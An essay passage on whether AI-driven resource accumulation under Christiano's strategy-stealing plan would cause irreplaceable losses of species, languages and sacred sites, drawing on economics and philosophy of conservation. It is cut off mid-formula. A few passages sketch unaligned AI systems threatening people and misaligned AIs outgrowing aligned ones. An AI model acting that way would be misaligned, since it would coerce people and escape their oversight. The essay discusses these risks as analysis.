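# Irreplaceable losses on Earth during rapid AI-driven growth

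## The plan to gather resources now and choose their use later

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want, and unaligned when it pursues some other goal. But people do not know what they want in the very long run, and they disagree about the parts they think they know. Under one influential plan, aligned AI systems gather resources and guard them on people's behalf, while people take as long as they need to decide what the resources are for. Here, the "accumulation period" is the time before that decision, and the "later choice" is the decision itself.

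Postponing a decision does little harm only if the things people might decide about still exist afterwards. On Earth, species, ecosystems, languages, historical records and living people can disappear while resources are being gathered. Some of these losses would happen with time anyway, but the growth itself would cause others, especially in an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves and physical output rises very fast. How much these losses count against the plan depends on what its supporters expect it to deliver.

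### Ninety-nine groups against one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like. This hope is based on the game theory in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

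In Taylor's games, each player picks an action, and a rule divides one unit of "shares" among the players. The division may depend on a fact about the environment that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is. If k = 100, for example, the majority splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing 1%, and each group independently draws its actions from the same distribution that the opponents use. The hundred groups are then interchangeable, so they have the same expected share, and the opponents can expect no more than a hundredth.

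The proof applies only to a large majority that knows its opponents' strategy. Small coalitions get no such guarantee, since Taylor also constructed symmetric games in which a majority takes nearly everything. A reader of the post pointed out that a coalition just short of two thirds may get only half. Copying is also harder outside the model, because the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. The majority therefore has to copy a method for turning its own situation into a strategy, and Taylor left open how to do this.

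Christiano's assumption carries the idea over to the real world. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, he supposed, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to use it for. The word is there because the two sides are in different positions. An AI that wants only paperclips can commit its resources to paperclips whenever it likes. People who have not made up their minds need resources that will still be useful whichever way they decide. (The name is a term of art. In some two-player games one can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy instead.)

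Christiano had several reasons for thinking the assumption roughly true. Money, energy, computing power and security are useful for almost any long-term goal, so a good plan for shaping the future usually includes a good plan for gathering them, and humans can use that part. An aligned AI as capable as its rival can search for plans in the same way and learn the same facts about how to gain influence, without watching what the rival does. He also argued that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals lose some influence once, but do not keep falling further behind. Finally, the range of possible long-run outcomes depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect, so the main open question is how much influence each party's preferences will have. Earth's contents are negligible compared with those stars, which is a fair way to count energy and matter but a doubtful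 way to count species.

He also listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, starting with the difficulty of alignment. Two of them directly concern the Earth.

Human fragility is one problem for this plan. An unaligned AI can threaten to kill people, and people may have no equivalent threat, because the AI does not need air, food or a tolerable climate. If living people must make the later choice, they will have to use some of their resources to stay alive and sane during the accumulation period, and the AI will not. Storing people for later revival might reduce the resources needed, if revival works.

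The other is that people care about much besides their long-run influence. They want to stay alive, they have scruples about how resources are gained, and they are attached to things that exist now. Christiano's simplest approximation was to ignore such preferences and count only those about the long term. This is reasonable for predicting who ends up with what, but the line between the two kinds of preference isn't always clear. Someone who wants there to be an Amazon rainforest in the year 3000 has a long-term preference, but no amount of influence in 2900 will satisfy it if the forest was destroyed in 2060 and nobody can restore it.

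### Letting AI systems do the competing

In 2021 Christiano generalised the plan into a proposal to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation covers thinking about what we want, learning, talking to one another and settling disagreements. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, political manoeuvring and war. He worried that competition would speed up as AI took it over and would push people towards whatever views and institutions win fights, whether or not they believe in them.

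In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. But a real pause would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thought this too demanding to rely on. So Alice and Bob have AI systems compete for them. The systems make money, fight if they must and keep Alice and Bob safe while they deliberate at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the systems how to use the resources they have won. If the systems are competent enough to protect Alice and Bob from the effects of the competition, what the two decide depends little on it.

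Christiano did not think deliberation could be cleanly separated from competition. Talking is part of deliberating, but it can also be used to manipulate. Alice and Bob may learn which of them has won before they have agreed how to treat the loser. Competition also disciplines people with bad habits of thought, and he found losing that discipline somewhat frightening. But he expected explosive growth and technology close to its limits within 50 to 100 years, and he wanted most people's lives to stay recognisable and change slowly in the meantime. Even if they moved into a simulation, which was the strangest version, he pictured them packing up their things from Earth and continuing the same story.

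The arrangement protects the deliberators. It protects a coral reef, or a village where six old people still speak the local language, only if somebody decides to include it before the deliberation is over.

The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a closely related idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that society should aim for a waystation, a state from which it can steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing which one. An earlier version of the idea, the "long reflection", was a stable period in which humanity is safe and debates what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill's provisional list of features of a good waystation includes both material abundance and "preserving optionality", which means keeping many futures possible. On Earth these two can conflict, because the quickest way to create abundance may destroy things that some of those futures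 need. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that we might delay space settlement and the widespread extraction of resources beyond Earth to keep options open. Christiano's plan instead has AI systems gather resources first, because whoever waits may lose their share to someone who does not.

### A share of what?

In the comments under Christiano's 2019 post, another researcher, Wei Dai, asked which of two things the strategy-stealing assumption meant. It might mean only that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, or it might also include the premise that the universe and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that people, Dai included, shifted between the two meanings, and suggested giving them separate names. The first can be called the narrow claim and the second the strong claim.

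The narrow claim is disputed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give some of their resources to humans, so misaligned variants, which keep theirs for their own goals, grow faster. In the model, the human share falls to a baseline level or below if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. A population of aligned AIs is stable only if the expected sanction on a misaligned one is at least as large as the share that aligned ones leave to humans. For example, if aligned AIs give up a fifth of their resources, the expected sanction must take at least a fifth of a misaligned AI's resources. Christiano's plan reduces this problem because its AI systems hold most of what they gather in trust and hand it over later. But anything they spend during the accumulation period,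 on feeding people or on leaving a forest standing, still slows their growth relative to misaligned systems.

Suppose the narrow claim still holds, and humans both start and finish with 99% of influence. Meanwhile their own AI systems, competing hard, clear the last valley where a certain frog lives and cover it with solar panels. The human share does not fall, and may even rise a little. But if people conclude after long reflection that they wanted a world with that frog in it, they will have 99% of the influence over a future without it. Taylor's model cannot represent this loss because its shares always add up to one. If the players destroyed half of what is being shared, every number in the theorem would stay the same.

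Dai came close to raising this problem in the same discussion. An unaligned AI might use up resources that would have served human goals in order to get resources that serve its own. If the humans' AI copies this strategy, then by the time people work out their goals, it is too late to save the resources those goals needed. Dai then set the objection aside because Christiano had described a related arrangement as temporary, ending before anyone had reached most of the universe's resources, say within a thousand years. That reply works for distant galaxies but much less well for the Earth, whose resources AI systems would reach first and where a thousand years is ample time to clear every forest.

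The frog example doesn't affect the narrow claim, but it may weaken the strong one. How much depends partly on the kind of loss. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working can't be recovered. People who worry about irreversible harm to nature must mean something more, and Sunstein identified two possible meanings. The first, from economics, is that when we expect to learn more, it is worth paying to keep open an option that an irreversible step would close. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some goods are qualitatively distinctive, so other goods can't simply replace them, though this doesn't make them infinitely valuable. Sunstein thought the first conception fitted climate change best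 and the second fitted the extinction of species best.

A change is irreversible if we never expect to have a way to undo it, and a thing is irreplaceable if no substitute would carry its full value. Burning a barrel of oil is irreversible, but another barrel will do just as well. The theft of a Vermeer can be reversed if the painting is found, even though the painting is irreplaceable. The hard cases are both irreversible and irreplaceable, or can be reversed only inadequately. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it, but not enough.

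The case for choosing later rests on option value, the idea that people should keep their options open while they learn. Each species that disappears in the meantime removes an option, so it counts against the plan by the plan's own standard, even if no one claims the species was irreplaceable.

### Five kinds of loss, four questions

"Loss" covers very different events, which four questions help to tell apart. Is a particular gone, meaning one individual thing, such as a single oak forest? Is a kind gone, meaning something that can have many instances, such as oak forest in general? Is the record gone, meaning the stored information or material from which someone might rebuild what was lost? Has someone been deprived? The table gives the usual answers for the five kinds of loss.

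| What disappears | Particular | Kind | Record | Who is deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A species | Its last living members | The species | May survive as a genome, seeds or frozen tissue | Animals that died, if they could suffer or enjoy life; people who valued the species |
| An ecosystem | This reef or forest | Only if it was the last of its type | Surveys and samples, rarely of every organism | The animals and people who lived in it |
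| A language or culture | One community's way of speaking and living | The language, if nobody else speaks it | Recordings, dictionaries, grammars | Its speakers and their descendants |
| A historical record | This manuscript or site | Usually none | Gone, unless someone made a copy | People whose past it documented, and those who would study it |
| A person | The person | None | Perhaps writings, scans or a preserved brain | The person who died, and those left behind |

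The answers differ most clearly for languages. Verdena Parker, the last fluent speaker of Hupa, a language of northern California, died on 7 March 2026 at the age of 90. According to the encyclopedia article *Verdena Parker*, she had worked regularly since 2008 with researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, who recorded her speaking it. The record survives, but the particular is gone, both Parker herself and the way of using Hupa that she had learned from her grandmother and kept up by talking to her mother every day. The kind, the Hupa language, may not be gone, even though she was its last fluent speaker. Her family's statement, in the Hoopa Valley Tribe's *Verdena Parker Commemoration*, names six of her students who serve as "Aunties" in an "Immersion Nest", so people are still learning the language from those she taught. Much of the deprivation happened long before 2026, when other Hupa children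 of her generation went to boarding schools, away from the families who would have taught them, and the later recordings did not restore what they had lost.

The only inhabitant of the Tanaru Indigenous Territory, in the western Brazilian Amazon, died in 2022. Outsiders called him the Man of the Hole, after the deep pits he dug. OPB's *The last member of a tribe in Brazil has died* (2022) reported that his name, ethnicity and language were unknown. He was the last of his people, and a language probably died with him, but nobody can confirm this without a record, because he may have spoken a dialect of a language that others still speak. Smithsonian magazine's *The Last Member of an Uncontacted Tribe in Brazil Has Died* reports that he made it clear to well-meaning visitors that he did not want contact, so recording him would have meant overriding the wishes of the one person who could still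 speak for his people.

Someone making the later choice in 2500, with enormous wealth and machines far better than ours at linguistics, could at least begin work on Hupa. They would have no record of any words from the language of the man at Tanaru, only his pits and the site of his hut.

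## The view that later wealth makes up for the losses

Whoever made the later choice in 2500 would lack the language of the man at Tanaru, and perhaps most of today's wild species, but would be vastly richer than anyone alive now. Some people think this is a good trade. They can value a frog species or a language and still believe that its value is finite, and that enough wealth can provide other things worth more.

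### Ten trillion other stars

Christiano left the Earth out of his accounts because he thought the range of long-run outcomes depends mostly on distant stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already estimated how many lives such stars could support in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could support 10²³ at once, and every second's delay in settling it would mean about a hundred trillion fewer human lives. His larger estimate was for simulated people. Advanced computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain may require 10¹⁷, so computers across the supercluster could simulate about 10³⁸ human lives per century.

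Even by the smaller estimate, the supercluster could hold roughly ten trillion times the Earth's present population. If the value of the future is the sum of the good lives in it, the loss of every wild species on Earth matters only as much as it changes that sum, and a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the stars would outweigh it.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a small part of their resources, while extinction wastes all of them. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a delay of a thousand years is no worse than an extra ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk.

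On the scale argument, the losses on Earth look small, but so does what we would give up by slowing down to avoid them. The argument favours accepting the losses only where restraint would risk our access to the stars, for example by letting an unaligned rival get ahead. Someone convinced by Bostrom's figures could still support an Earth reserve, a region kept for the Earth's existing life while growth goes on elsewhere.

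The argument also depends on adding up gains and losses, so that a large enough gain in one place outweighs any finite loss in another. Someone who thinks that a future without wild forests would be badly flawed, however many happy people it contained, can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still reject the conclusion. The two sides disagree about how well other good things can replace the ones that disappear, a question economists have studied for decades.

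### Machines in exchange for minerals

Robert Solow, who had won a Nobel Prize for his theory of economic growth, argued in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992) that a sustainable society must conserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". In his view, each generation should leave the next one able to live at least as well as it did but, with rare exceptions, does not owe it any particular thing. People value most natural resources for their uses, so a generation that uses up copper can make up for it by leaving its successors anything that serves the same purposes.

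John Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, worked out how large the repayment must be. His model economy makes a single product from labour, machines and a finite stock of a mineral. The rent on a tonne of the mineral is its price minus the cost of extracting one more tonne. Hartwick proved that if the economy is efficient and invests exactly its mineral rents in new machines, consumption per person stays constant. The society in effect turns its mineral into machines and, as Hartwick put it in a summary, lives off the current flow from machines and labour.

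A finite stock of a mineral can last forever under some conditions. Suppose 1% more machines raise output by 0.3%, and 1% more mineral raises it by 0.1%. If extraction costs nothing, rents are a tenth of output, and investing them adds the same number of machines every year. Each time the stock of machines doubles, the economy can make the same output with an eighth of the mineral. Extraction falls so fast that total use over all future time is finite, so a finite stock can cover it. If we swap the two percentages, doubling the machines reduces the mineral needed by only about a fifth, so total use grows without limit and the stock runs out. The general condition for an economy of this type, given in *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000), is that machines must contribute a larger share of output than the resource does.

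An accumulation period would easily meet Hartwick's standard. AI systems gathering resources for a later decision would consume little and invest nearly everything they earned in more machines, which is far more than the rule requires. Solow said that the cardinal sin is consuming the rents from mining, not mining itself, and an industrial explosion would consume a smaller share of those rents than any economy in history.

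But Asheim and Buchholz point out that the rule assumes a constant population and constant technology. A society can also follow it for a while and still consume more than it can sustain. In the example above, this happens if the economy uses the mineral too quickly because its initial output is too high.

The rule also needs correct prices. Asheim and Buchholz borrow an analogy from Richard Norgaard, in which a society lives by harvesting a forest. Letting the trees grow does more for its descendants than stockpiling saws. At correct prices, extra saws would be worth almost nothing, and the rule would direct investment to the trees. At the wrong prices, the society could cut down its forest, stockpile saws and believe it had kept its capital intact. Solow acknowledged that finding the right prices takes guesswork, and that environmental assets have no market price to start from.

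Solow also left some things out of the calculation. He supposed that nearly everyone would want to preserve Yosemite or the Lincoln Memorial for its own sake, and that the calculus of trade-offs does not apply to things that really are irreplaceable. He treated these as rare exceptions, but some people would extend the exception to every forest or every species. Hartwick's result is not enough even for someone who would not go that far, because people in his model value the mineral only as a way of making other things, while many people care about forests directly.

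### A formula for substitution

When people care about nature directly, substitution has to take place in their welfare as well as in the factory. Let C be the quantity of produced goods, E the quantity of nature, and a the weight on produced goods, between 0 and 1. Economists often write welfare as

U = [a·C^r + (1−a)·E^r]^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s.

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. As s becomes very large, r approaches 1 and welfare becomes a plain weighted sum, much like Bostrom's total of lives. As s approaches zero, welfare depends on whichever good is scarcer, as with left and right shoes. If s is greater than 1, enough produced goods can make up for having no nature at all. If s is 1 or less, welfare falls to zero when nature does, however many produced goods people have.

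The formula also gives nature a price, meaning the amount of C that would just make up for losing one small unit of E. This price is the extra welfare from a unit of E divided by the extra welfare from a unit of C. Differentiating U gives

price of E = ((1−a)/a) · (E/C)^(r−1) = ((1−a)/a) · (C/E)^(1/s),

because 1 − r = 1/s. If we take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time, the constant disappears:

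growth rate of the price = (1/s) · (growth rate of C − growth rate of E).

Nature therefore becomes more expensive whenever produced goods grow faster than it does, and the price rises faster the worse the substitutes are.

The table shows how much s affects the share of welfare people lose when nature halves or disappears, at today's wealth and after produced goods have grown 1,000-fold. Here a = 0.9, and C and E each start at one unit.

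| Elasticity s | Nature halves, today | Nature disappears, today | Nature halves, 1,000-fold wealth | Nature disappears, 1,000-fold wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 7% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| 1.67 | 6% | 23% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Halving nature today reduces welfare by a similar amount in every row, between 6% and 9%. After 1,000-fold growth, the same loss reduces welfare by half in the first row and by almost nothing in the last.

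With s = 0.5, welfare can never exceed ten times the amount of nature that remains. A thousandfold increase in wealth raises welfare less than tenfold if nature stays as it is, and doesn't quite make up for losing 90% of nature. Adding the resources of the whole Virgo Supercluster to C would barely change these results. With s = 1.67, the same growth multiplies welfare by about 782 if nature stays as it is and by about 768 if nature vanishes, so the formula rates a rich future without nature far above the present.

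We cannot tell from a rising price of nature which of these worlds we live in. Even with s = 1.67, 1,000-fold growth in C makes a unit of nature about 63 times as expensive. But wealth grows much faster than the price, so nature becomes less important, with its total value falling from 11% to 0.7% of the value of produced goods. With s = 0.5, the price of nature rises a millionfold, and nature ends up worth over a hundred times as much as all produced goods.

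### What people would pay today

One way to estimate s is to compare what richer and poorer people would pay for the same environmental benefit. If produced goods are poor substitutes for nature, willingness to pay should rise steeply with income, because people with plenty of produced goods would give up many of them for a little more nature. In the formula, a 1% rise in C with E unchanged raises the price of E by 1/s per cent. The income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage rise in what people would pay for each 1% rise in income, is therefore 1/s.

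Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, estimated this elasticity from surveys in which researchers had asked people what they would pay for cleaner air, protected forests and other benefits of nature. They gathered 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay, from 396 studies covering 74 countries. Their central estimate was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. This implies that s is about 1.7, and somewhere between 1.38 and 2.22. (The 1.67 in the table comes from rounding 0.59 to 0.6.)

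Between 1993 and 2016, world output per person grew by 1.82% a year. They averaged five indicators of nature, covering forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and the climate, and found a decline of 1.01% a year. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives a price for nature that rises by about 1.7% a year relative to market goods. The figure for forests was lower, at 1.3%, mainly because forest area shrank by only 0.11% a year.

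These results support the view that wealth can compensate for losses. The whole confidence interval for s lies above 1, where wealth can in principle make up even for a complete loss. The results also suggest that small losses become easier to compensate for as people grow richer. The sum needed to compensate for losing one wetland rises over time, but more slowly than income, so it takes up a shrinking share of income.

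Public authorities mostly make an assumption even more favorable to this view. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues report in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (*Science*, 2024) that most official guidance on weighing costs and benefits keeps the value of nature's services constant however rich people become, which amounts to treating produced goods as perfect substitutes for those services. They propose that governments raise the value each year by the income elasticity times the gap between the two growth rates, which is the price rule derived above.

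They suggest a default elasticity of 1, a compromise between survey estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 and expert judgements as high as 2. If incomes grow by 2% a year and governments discount the future at 2%, this elasticity raises the present value of a century of services from a stable ecosystem by 131%. For ecosystems declining as fast as the Living Planet Index, which tracks wildlife populations, the increase is more than 1,200%.

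An elasticity of 1 means s = 1, the middle row of the table, where no amount of wealth makes up for losing everything. Drupp and colleagues chose this default for appraising ordinary public projects, so it isn't a forecast of how people would feel on a planet without wild nature. Still, choosing this cautious value, which is well within the range economists use, is enough to change whether wealth can make up for total loss.

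### From one wetland to all of them

The survey evidence covers ordinary incomes and mostly modest changes. In the 735 pairs, average income was about $38,000 a year and average willingness to pay was $164, or less than half a per cent of income. Where a study offered several sizes of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest. Someone deciding whether to pay $164 for a local forest can assume there will be other forests, but not when the question is about all forests. Drupp and colleagues list this step from small projects to the whole world among the limits of their study.

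Incomes raise a similar problem, because a thousandfold increase would take that average to $38 million a year, far beyond anything in the data. The elasticity may change as incomes rise. In the quarter of the sample with the highest incomes it was 1.91, which implies an s of about 0.52, close to the worst row of the table. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54, and a simpler split at the median income showed almost no difference between the two halves, so I don't put much weight on it. But anyone who expects s to stay at 1.7 through a thousandfold rise in wealth is also extrapolating, and against the little evidence there is.

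The formula may also fail before nature runs out. It assumes that s stays the same however little nature remains, but people may need some minimum amount. In that case, the price rises steeply as nature approaches the minimum, and below it no quantity of produced goods would make up for the loss. If the minimum is 50% of today's nature and 55% is left, then with the growth rates above, the price would rise by about 7.6% a year instead of 1.7%.

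Comparing rich and poor people cannot reveal such a minimum. Extra income changes C but not E, so in this version of the formula a 10% rise in income raises willingness to pay by about 6% wherever the minimum lies. An elasticity of 0.59 is equally consistent with a minimum of zero and a minimum of 90% of the nature that exists now.

The estimate of s also relies on a single number for nature, an average of five indicators in which cleaner air can cancel out a fall in wildlife populations. For someone who cares about birdsong, the average already substitutes cleaner air for birds, and the estimate does not measure how good a substitute that is.

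The effect of allowing for uncertainty about s depends on whether one averages percentage losses or welfare. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to s = 1.67 and a 10% chance to s = 0.5, and considers a future with 1,000 times today's wealth and no nature. The average percentage loss is about 11.5%, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Averaging welfare itself, in units where today's level is 1, gives a loss of about 13 out of 705, or less than 2%, because wealth raises welfare much more when it substitutes well for nature. Which average to use depends on whether a unit of welfare means the same thing under both values of s, and surveys of willingness to pay cannot settle that.

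Under the plan to choose later, people would first reflect on questions such as how far produced goods can replace nature. Surveys record what people think now, before that reflection. Using an estimate from these surveys to justify a permanent loss would settle part of the later choice in advance.

### Paying to keep and being paid to lose

All of these estimates come from asking people what they would pay, and nobody can pay more than they have. Researchers can also ask how much money people would demand to accept a loss. In a typical experiment described by Horowitz in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, a researcher gives one person a coffee mug and asks how much money they would take to return it, then asks someone without a mug how much they would pay for one. The first amount is usually much larger than the second, by a ratio much higher than most economists would have expected.

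Michael Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that under standard economic theory, when a good has no close substitutes, the compensation people demand to give it up can be far larger than what they would pay to get it. If a shop sells identical mugs for $5, nobody will pay much more than that to get one or need much more to part with one. If nothing can replace the good, people still can't pay more than they have, but the compensation they demand has no upper limit.

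The welfare formula shows the same pattern. If s = 1.67, someone at today's wealth would pay up to 16% of their consumption to prevent the loss of 90% of nature and would accept an 18% increase as compensation, so it hardly matters which of the two a researcher asks about. If s = 0.5, they would pay half of their consumption to prevent the loss, and no increase in consumption would compensate them.

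Experiments give this explanation some support. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, a 1994 article in the *American Economic Review*, reports that the two values converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, which have close substitutes. The gap persisted for a reduction in health risk, which has no close substitute, even after repeated trading with full information. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, also found a smaller gap for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market ones. On average, people demanded about 3.3 times what they would pay, and about 6.2 times for environmental goods.

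Poor substitutes probably do not explain the whole gap. Even with s = 0.5, someone facing the loss of half of all nature would pay 10% of their consumption to prevent it and accept 12.5% as compensation. That is far less than a sixfold gap, and most surveys concern much smaller changes, for which the gap should be smaller still. People may dislike losses as such, or they may name a high price because they have never had to sell anything of the kind. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap shrinks when people have experience of valuing the good, and that it is smaller in more recent studies. For a mug, this is a reason to trust the answers people give after gaining experience, but nobody can gain experience of selling the last population of a frog.

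Which of the two questions is right depends on who is entitled to the Earth's species and forests. If they are part of what AI systems hold in trust under Christiano's plan, then using them up takes something from the people who will make the later choice, and the relevant figure is what those people would accept in return. If they belong to whoever clears the land first, the relevant figure is what people would pay to stop the clearing, which will be lower the poorer those people are at the time.

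## The view that nothing can make up for the loss of a particular thing

If we measure nature by area, the welfare formula lets a hectare of newly planted forest fully make up for the loss of a hectare of ancient forest, because both add the same amount to E. This holds even when s is so low that no quantity of produced goods could make up for the loss. Some philosophers object to this whatever the value of s. They think an individual forest, building or manuscript can matter as the particular thing it is, so that we have reason to regret its loss even if something equally good, or a little better, replaces it.

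### Melting down a statue

The best-known defence of this view is G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). Cohen uses "conservatism" to mean a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when more valuable things could replace them. He was a Marxist, and he did not mean a political programme.

Suppose the owner of a fine bronze statue can melt it down and cast a slightly finer one. If only the total amount of beauty matters, the owner should do it. Cohen thought this would mistreat the first statue. People value a fine statue for itself, but an owner who melts it down for a small gain treats it only as a means to beauty, to be replaced when a better one is available.

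Cohen distinguished this from a more familiar kind of attachment. He kept one eraser for his whole academic career and would have hated to lose it, even for another with the same rounded shape and dingy colour. The eraser mattered because of its history with him, but the reason to keep the statue doesn't depend on any such history. *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* (Matthes, 2013) quotes Cohen's remark that there is a reason not to destroy even a picture painted five minutes ago to make a better one from its pigment.

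This view covers even an undiscovered species of beetle, provided the species is valuable in itself. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) contrasts it with the view of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly consists in seeing reasons to preserve it. On Scheffler's view, we have these reasons only for valuable things that we do value. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) starts from the pain of breaking an attachment to something that has become part of one's life. On either account, villagers have a reason to keep the oak they meet under, but nobody has this kind of reason to keep the undiscovered beetle.

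Nebel also found a gap in Cohen's argument. Even if we should care about a thing itself and not merely about the value in it, it doesn't follow that we should refuse to swap it. Someone might treasure a dress because Princess Diana wore it, then lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is just as valuable in the same way. They may have little to regret, even though they never saw the first dress as a mere tool. Some things that are good in themselves, such as sandcastles and pleasant sensations, also give us no reason to make them last. Nebel instead bases the reason to preserve something on concern for things that can themselves fare well or badly. The clearest cases are people and animals. Killing a contented elephant to make room for a slightly more contented one does not benefit the first elephant.

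### A forest with a different past

In "Faking Nature" (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot argued against what he called the restoration thesis, that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying what was there. A mining company relies on this thesis when it promises to put back a wild forest after digging it up. Light (1998) explains in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature* that Elliot compared ecological restoration to art forgery. A forged Vermeer may look exactly right, but Vermeer didn't paint it. Similarly, people value a wild forest partly for its origin, which landscape architects working from a survey can't give a new forest. Elliot thought the new forest had some value, but less than the old one, however well it was made.

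Light rejected the comparison with forgery. He likened repairing land that people have already damaged to mending an old painting, and called it benevolent restoration. He called restoration malicious when someone offers it to justify doing the damage, as the mining company does. By this standard, a plan to clear ecosystems now because richer people can rebuild them later is also malicious, even if everyone involved means well.

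Elliot's argument relies on a thing's history, but Cohen's statue example does not. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give two cases that separate the value of history from the value of existence alone. In the first, Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its rare material for an even better statue, *Eve*. Most of us would want to keep *David*. In the second, he has made *Eve* without touching *David*, and immediately wants to destroy *Eve* to make something better still. The case for letting him do it seems much stronger, even though *Eve* exists and is beautiful, just like *David*. The difference is that *Eve* has not had centuries of admirers. If Pugh and colleagues are right, a thing's existence alone gives us only a weak reason to keep it, and most of the remaining reason comes from its history.

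In *Irreplaceable Value*, Bradford (2024) defines a thing as having irreplaceable value when it is valuable in itself because of properties that nothing else could ever have. One of Bradford's examples is the sarcophagus of Tutankhamun. A sculptor could match its stone and carving, but not its three thousand years in the tomb. If it were destroyed, new masterpieces could restore the world's total value without fully replacing the sarcophagus.

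Martin (1979) argued in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* that utilitarianism cannot justify keeping things that are irreplaceable because of their history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) is more cautious, because people who want the best outcome can count historical significance as part of what makes an outcome good. They will then want to keep *David* too, though they would still trade it for enough of something else. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also finds that Cohen's examples do not favour his view over ordinary theories of value, but offers a new example that does. Philosophers still disagree about whether we have stronger reasons to preserve historic things than to create new things of equal value.

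### Paying for a sacred site

In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach iron ore. The shelters were sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, who saw them as a tangible link to their past. Suppose the company had offered to pay whatever it took to put this right.

Goodin (2010) writes in *Theories of compensation* that compensation is meant to right what would otherwise be wrongful injuries to people or their property. He distinguishes means-replacing compensation, which gives people new means to the ends they already had, from ends-displacing compensation, which helps them pursue different ends so that they are as well off overall as before. For example, if a factory poisons a farmer's well, piping in water would be means-replacing compensation, and paying for a holiday would be ends-displacing compensation.

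At Juukan Gorge, the company could build a centre where elders can teach and families can gather. This would replace the means to some of the community's ends. But another of their ends was to be in the place their ancestors used, and no other place can serve that end, not even one with an exact replica of the shelters. A clinic or a trust fund would serve different ends. The community may badly need the clinic, and may value it more than the cultural centre, but it would not replace the shelters.

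Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, applied the distinction to people in small island states who are losing their homelands. A homeland can have historical, personal and sacred value, and Madock concluded that both forms of compensation for it are inadequate, impossible or inappropriate. Ends-displacing compensation can even add to the harm. This might happen at a place like Juukan Gorge if the company regards its payment as settling the matter, because that implies the shelters always had a price.

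The plan to choose later relies on flexible influence because resources are a means to almost any end, except those that involve a particular thing. A share of the Virgo Supercluster would be more than enough for someone who wants there to be beautiful rock shelters. But if someone wants to stand where their own ancestors sheltered, and those shelters are gone, the plan can offer only ends-displacing compensation, which helps them pursue other ends instead.

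### How much the old thing should count

Harold Nicolson, a British writer, said in 1944 that he would face a firing squad to save Giotto's frescoes and let his sons die to save St Mark's in Venice. His principle was that "the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable". Matthes, who quotes him, finds this distasteful, partly because it implies that Nicolson's sons were replaceable. The principle is also mistaken. A fresco may be valuable in a way that nothing else quite is, but that doesn't determine how valuable it is. The owner of an irreplaceable painting can still have good reasons to sell it.

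Cohen did not claim that nothing can make up for the loss of a particular thing. He accepted that it could be right to demolish an old building if the greatest building ever would replace it, though a conservative might still be distraught about the old one. Pugh and colleagues note that he also thought justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. He would therefore have supported clearing some forests if that were the only way to end an unjust poverty. At Juukan Gorge, however, justice to the traditional owners was itself a reason to leave the shelters standing.

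We can write a view like Cohen's as a rule. Replace the old thing only if

V(new) > (1 + m) · V(old),

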